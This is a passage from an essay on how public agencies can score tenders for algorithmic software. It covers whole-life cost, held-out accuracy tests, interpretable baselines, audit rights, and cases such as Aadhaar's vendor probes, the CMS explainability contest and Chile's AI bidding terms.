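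A minimum standard gives vendors less reason to improve. If a tender demands an AUROC of 0.70 and then picks the cheapest bid, every vendor will supply 0.70, even if it could reach 0.75 for a little more money. Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer does better by scoring bids with a formula that reflects what it really wants. They later found that scoring auctions also do better than bargaining with suppliers (Asker and Cantillon, 2010).

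US states use this method for roadworks. By 2003, 38 of them scored bids for large, urgent projects by adding a charge for each day of work to the construction cost, to reflect the time that drivers lose. At $20,000 a day, a $10m bid with a 100-day schedule counts as $12m, so it loses to a $10.5m bid with a 60-day schedule, which counts as $11.7m. The method works because anyone can count the days. If nobody could, contractors could win by promising unrealistically short schedules.

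Asker and Cantillon assume in all their results that quality is "contractible", meaning that a contract can specify it and the buyer can enforce it. An untested accuracy figure doesn't meet that condition. A vendor can write 0.78 on a form as easily as 0.73, so a formula that rewards claimed accuracy mostly encourages bigger claims.

### Two bids over five years

In this invented example, a state benefits agency wants software that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error. It gives 60 points for quality and 40 for cost:

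quality points = 60 × (AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (best AUROC − 0.5)

cost points = 40 × lowest cost ÷ the bid's own cost

The formula subtracts 0.5 because a random ranking would score that much. Two vendors bid:

| | Bid A (opaque) | Bid B (auditable) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC the vendor claims | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| AUROC in the agency's own test | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Price in year 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Price in each of years 2 to 5 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
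| Audits over five years | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of leaving | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Whole-life cost | $2.25m | $1.375m |

The winner depends on which of these figures the agency puts into the formula:

| What the agency scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed accuracy, first-year price | 100 | 55 |
| Tested accuracy, first-year price | 100 | 65 |
| Claimed accuracy, whole-life cost | 84 | 87 |
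| Tested accuracy, whole-life cost | 84 | 97 |

The cost measure affects the result more than the test does. With a test alone, A still gets full marks, because it is slightly more accurate than B and costs a fifth as much in the first year. Counting whole-life cost without a test puts B ahead, but A would have won by 84 to 83 if its vendor had claimed 0.81 instead of 0.78.

The agency has to estimate the costs of auditing and leaving each system, and A's vendor might dispute the estimates. But B still wins, by 97 to 90, if the agency counts only the five years of prices.

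A would beat B despite costing $875,000 more if its tested AUROC were above about 0.80. The formula therefore values each extra hundredth of AUROC at about $110,000, and the agency should check that the improvement is worth that much to it. For example, if an extra hundredth helps caseworkers find 200 more errors over five years, and correcting each error is worth $400, the improvement is worth only $80,000.

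Another flaw of formulas like this one is that each bid's points depend on the other bids. Suppose a third vendor offers a nearly useless product, with an AUROC of 0.55, for $50,000 over the five years. It loses with 53 points, but its low price cuts A's cost points from 24 to 1 and B's from 40 to 1, so A now beats B by 61 to 59. Formulas that subtract the price from a money value for quality, the kind Asker and Cantillon's results cover, avoid this problem. If the buyer values each hundredth of AUROC above 0.5 at $100,000, A scores $50,000 and B scores $825,000, regardless of who else bids.

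### A simple model to beat

The agency in the example compares the bids only with each other, so it could pay $1.375m for something it doesn't need. Rudin's proposed rule would prevent this by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs just as well. Selling a black box when such a model exists could count as a form of false advertising.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, states the rule more strictly: whoever deploys the black box must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the survey, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. That is partly because the proof is hard to give. CORELS can prove that no better short list of rules exists, but nobody can search every kind of simple model.

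Rudin also suggests a weaker duty that vendors could meet. An organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A vendor has an incentive to build a poor interpretable model for comparison, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage that.

An agency can avoid the problem by building or commissioning the simple model itself. It then tests that model the same way as the bids and considers only bids that beat it by a margin announced in advance. Suppose the simple model is a points table and the margin is 0.03. If the table scored 0.68, both A and B would qualify. If it scored 0.71, neither would, and the agency could use the table.

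The main cost of an interpretable baseline is skilled labour. Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take effort and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. If an agency commissions a baseline model and publishes it, others with similar data can at least use it too. A baseline is much less useful for software that has to read letters or scans.

No public body is known to have written Rudin's rule into a tender. A US contest came close by making explainability a condition of entry. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health insurance programme, sought explainable machine-learning models that could find signs of fraud in Medicare claims. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* describes the contest as a "market-based research challenge", and CMS later wrote in a white paper that it wanted to learn how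 ready the industry was to use such models.

Ten teams reached the final. Moore, writing for the Senior Citizens League, reports that CMS gave each of them a limited dataset on 30 October 2025 and that they had until 1 December to test their approach and report the results. The trial used the buyer's data, but the teams tested their own work, so it offered less protection against exaggeration than a hidden test would.

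The consulting firm Milliman won the contest, and CMS will use its model to direct investigators to high-risk claims and reduce false alarms, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*. CMS also told the teams that they could use their work in future contract bids, which gave them a commercial reason to build models that people can understand. Because the contest excluded models that weren't explainable, it doesn't show whether explainable models perform better.

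### A test on cases the vendor hasn't seen

A held-out test measures accuracy, so the formula can safely reward it without relying on the vendor's promises. The vendor can take the test without revealing its model, either by installing the software on the agency's computers or by receiving the test cases without their outcomes and returning a score for each.

The agency could cheaply test products on old claims that staff have already rechecked, but staff probably rechecked them because they looked suspicious. A product that does well on suspicious claims may do worse on ordinary ones. To get a fair sample, the agency might have to recheck 2,000 claims chosen at random. At half an hour per claim and $40 an hour, that would cost $40,000, or about 3% of B's whole-life cost.

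Even with 2,000 claims, 300 of them containing errors, chance could move a product's measured AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction. The test could show that A falls short of the 0.78 claimed for it, but not that A, at 0.73, is better than B, at 0.72. The formula still gives A almost three extra points for that difference. An agency could avoid rewarding luck by treating very close results as a tie.

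Vendors can also learn to pass a test without improving their product. Suppose a vendor can submit 20 versions of its software, each with a true AUROC of 0.72. If the versions make largely unrelated mistakes, luck alone could raise the best result to about 0.75. The agency should therefore accept one entry from each vendor and withhold results for individual cases until it has chosen a winner. It also needs to test the software on new cases during the contract, in case the vendor switches to a cheaper model.

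Even a good test doesn't measure everything that matters. Asker and Cantillon note that when a contract can cover only some aspects of quality, it can create perverse incentives. A vendor that earns 60 points for AUROC and none for a readable screen will spend its money on AUROC, even if caseworkers then misread the scores. The agency could have a few caseworkers use each product for a day and include their error rate in the quality score.

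### A price for every year

Scoring whole-life cost removes the advantage of a low introductory price. It also counts some of the costs of a vendor's opacity against its bid. In the example, A's audits would cost the agency $225,000 more than B's, and that difference counts against A.

The method works only if the figures for later years are accurate. If vendors can supply estimates, they will supply low ones, just as they overstate accuracy when no one tests it. The agency should therefore count only prices that bind the vendor, such as a fee for each of the five years and a fixed charge for exporting the data. The agency can make its own estimate of the other costs of leaving the vendor, using the same method for every bid.

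When the cost of running AI is falling, an agency with a fixed-price contract might still be paying year-one rates in year five. A price cap helps more, because the vendor can't charge above it but the agency can ask for less if the market price drops.

India used a version of this method around 2010 to choose software for Aadhaar, its national identity system. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives each resident one 12-digit number. To stop people from getting a second number, its software compares each applicant's fingerprints and iris images with those of everyone already enrolled. Sharma (2016), in *UIDAI's Public Policy Innovations*, explains that UIDAI supplied the computers but awarded the work on the combined cost of hardware and software. A vendor whose program needed twice as many computers therefore had to charge less for its software to offset the extra hardware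 cost. UIDAI's calculation was narrower than a whole-life cost, which would also include audits and the expense of leaving the vendor.

### Paying for results the buyer has checked

UIDAI kept rewarding performance after it signed the contracts. It chose three vendors instead of one by offering the second- and third-best bidders a place if they accepted the winner's price. All three started with the same database, and UIDAI paid them for each applicant they checked. It used a formula based on accuracy, speed and hardware use to decide how many new applicants each vendor received. If a million people enrolled in a day, a vendor whose share rose from 30% to 40% would be paid for another 100,000 checks that day.

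UIDAI measured the vendors' accuracy without telling them when. It checked their answers using probes, which made up a small fraction of the applications. When one vendor reported a duplicate, UIDAI sent the case to the other two without telling them why. It suspended any vendor whose accuracy fell below a threshold until the vendor demonstrated that it had improved its software.

A UIDAI spokesperson told Deccan Herald that no identity system had tried dividing work by performance before. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* is more critical, describing Aadhaar's technology as proprietary and saying that very few details of its architecture are public. It also notes that the vendors compete for work, an arrangement meant to reduce lock-in. The two accounts are compatible, since UIDAI could verify results without opening the software. But verifying results doesn't explain to someone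 why the software wrongly treated them as a duplicate.

Sharma, UIDAI's first director general, calls the project a success. The paper explains the incentive well but doesn't report how accurate the three vendors were, so it can't show how much the incentive improved accuracy.

A benefits agency could copy the probes by slipping fully rechecked claims into each month's batch. It would struggle to justify using three vendors, since it would have to connect three systems to its files. The buyer also has to be able to find out the correct answer, so the approach wouldn't work for a court that jails everyone with a high risk score and never learns what they would have done if released.

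Asker and Cantillon suggest making the promised score binding instead of the exact offer, which works with a single vendor. If quality turns out lower than promised, the price must fall until the score matches the one promised. At $100,000 per hundredth of AUROC, a vendor that promised 0.78 and delivered 0.73 would lose $500,000, so it would do better to promise 0.73. US highway authorities already use rewards and penalties of this kind.

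Vendors will raise their prices to cover the risk if the measurement is noisy. A test that can be wrong by 0.03 could cost an honest vendor $300,000, so the agency would need a larger sample or a margin within which it makes no deduction.

### Points for audit access

A buyer could also give points to vendors that let an outsider examine their model, data and logs. An honest vendor gives up little by granting access, and access makes the other promises in the bid easier to enforce.

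However, adding a few points for access doesn't fix a bad scoring formula. Suppose the agency sets aside 10 points for access, gives them all to B, and reduces all other points by a tenth. If it still scores claimed accuracy and first-year price, A wins by 90 to 60. If it scores whole-life cost instead, the access points are partly unnecessary, because B already benefits from being cheaper to audit. It makes more sense to require basic audit rights from every bidder and include the cost of using them in the score. Minimum standards are generally weak, but this one is an exception because an agency that can examine everything it needs gains little from more access.

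Audit rights do little if the agency never uses them. The agency should set aside money for audits when it awards the contract. A vendor that expects an audit has more reason to keep good records.

Chile has come closest to writing this kind of accountability into tenders. In December 2022 its procurement agency, ChileCompra, introduced standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. World Privacy Forum reports that the terms were mandatory for about a year and required "statistical equity", or fairness in how a system treats different groups. Every bidder had to meet this requirement, so it did not reward vendors that went further. Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* lists the terms as no longer in force.

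ChileCompra developed the documents through two pilot purchases, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025). The National Health Fund bought a model to prevent fraud, and the Public Defender's Office bought one to measure the quality of its outsourced legal work. Romina Garrido, who coordinated the project with ChileCompra, concluded that a tender should describe the problem instead of a specific solution. This would also leave room for a points table.

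The framework from the pilots is now part of an official directive. According to the OECD, the directive proposes contract clauses on algorithmic audits and says that people must be able to understand decisions made with AI. But these are recommendations, so Chilean agencies can leave them out.

### The case against requiring simple models

A buyer could go further and admit only interpretable models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) that this restriction usually wastes useful information. In their theory, a regulator oversees a lender whose aims differ from its own. The regulator cannot read a complex model in full and sees only a summary of how its scores relate to a few variables. It can either require a model simple enough to read in full or allow any model whose summary looks acceptable.

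A complex lending model predicts repayment better than a simple one, but it may hide choices that the regulator would reject. Requiring a simple model gives the regulator full control. That is the better option only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in a few variables than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. If repayment depends on hundreds of facts, but the two sides disagree only about how the model should treat minority applicants, a few well-chosen variables can capture most of the disagreement. The regulator should then allow the complex model and check those variables.

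Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables each. They compared how often the lender's score would approve minority and non-minority applicants:

| Rule for the lender | Approval gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 |
| Simple model only | 3.5 |
| Complex model, checked on the variables that best summarise it | 0.9 |
| Complex model, checked on the variables most closely related to minority status | Close to 0 |

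The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse, so on these measures it was worse for both the lender and the regulator.

Simplicity can even create a conflict between buyer and vendor. A hospital and a software vendor might agree about how each fact affects a patient's risk but serve different patients. With enough data, a flexible model suits both. A model limited to a few facts trades accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and the best trade-off for the vendor's typical patient may be wrong for the hospital's.

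This is good evidence against a blanket ban on complex models, but it doesn't refute Rudin's rule, which applies only when a simple model performs as well. The comparison may also make simple models look worse than they are, because the one tested was a linear regression on a few variables. A better-designed interpretable model might have come closer to the complex model's performance. The targeted check works only if the regulator knows what it is worried about and can examine the real model, so the result supports audit access at least as much as it supports using complex models.

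In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two firms that sell an AI-based product such as loans. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which kind of explanation suits them. The researchers find that making explanations compulsory often leaves society better off, but that requiring full explanations can hurt both firms and customers.

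This is because firms compete less fiercely on price when their products differ. If both firms explain everything, customers can no longer choose between them by their explanations, so quality becomes the main difference. In one version of the model, the cheaper firm then cuts its quality to the minimum, because offering quality closer to its rival's would start a price war.

In the model, explanations cost nothing and don't affect accuracy, so it omits the usual objections to requiring them. Its customers can also choose between two lenders, whereas a claimant can't take their claim to a different benefits office. An agency that scores quality can also penalise a vendor for reducing it. The argument is therefore stronger against a market-wide law than against the terms of a single tender.

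### Fewer bidders, small firms and small buyers

Tenders with demanding conditions may attract fewer bids. Sharma reports that UIDAI imposed difficult conditions and still had no shortage of private participants. But that project covered more than a billion people, so vendors could spread their costs widely and hope to win similar work elsewhere, advantages they wouldn't have with a county that wants to rank 10,000 claims.

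Losing a bidder matters only if it might have made the best offer. A vendor that refuses a test that reveals nothing about its code is probably not a great loss, but a small firm that can't afford to take part may be. If installing a product for testing costs $20,000 and the firm wins one tender in four, it spends an average of $80,000 on tests for every contract it wins, which a large vendor would hardly notice. The agency could instead pay three shortlisted bidders $20,000 each, for a total of $60,000, or about 4% of B's whole-life cost.

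Small buyers may also struggle to afford testing, because a test costs about as much for a cheap product as for an expensive one. It makes no sense to spend $40,000 rechecking claims before buying software that costs $30,000 a year. Ten councils could each recheck 200 claims and share a test of 2,000. Each could also look at the results for its own 200, in case its claimants differ from the rest, though so few cases would reveal only a large difference. The councils would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, because a vendor that found out what was in them could gain an advantage with all ten.

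A state could also run the test once and let cities buy through its contract, so that they get the test results as well as the state's price. For a subscription that costs a few thousand dollars, even a shared test may be too much trouble, and a council's best protection is a short contract that it can cancel without a fee.
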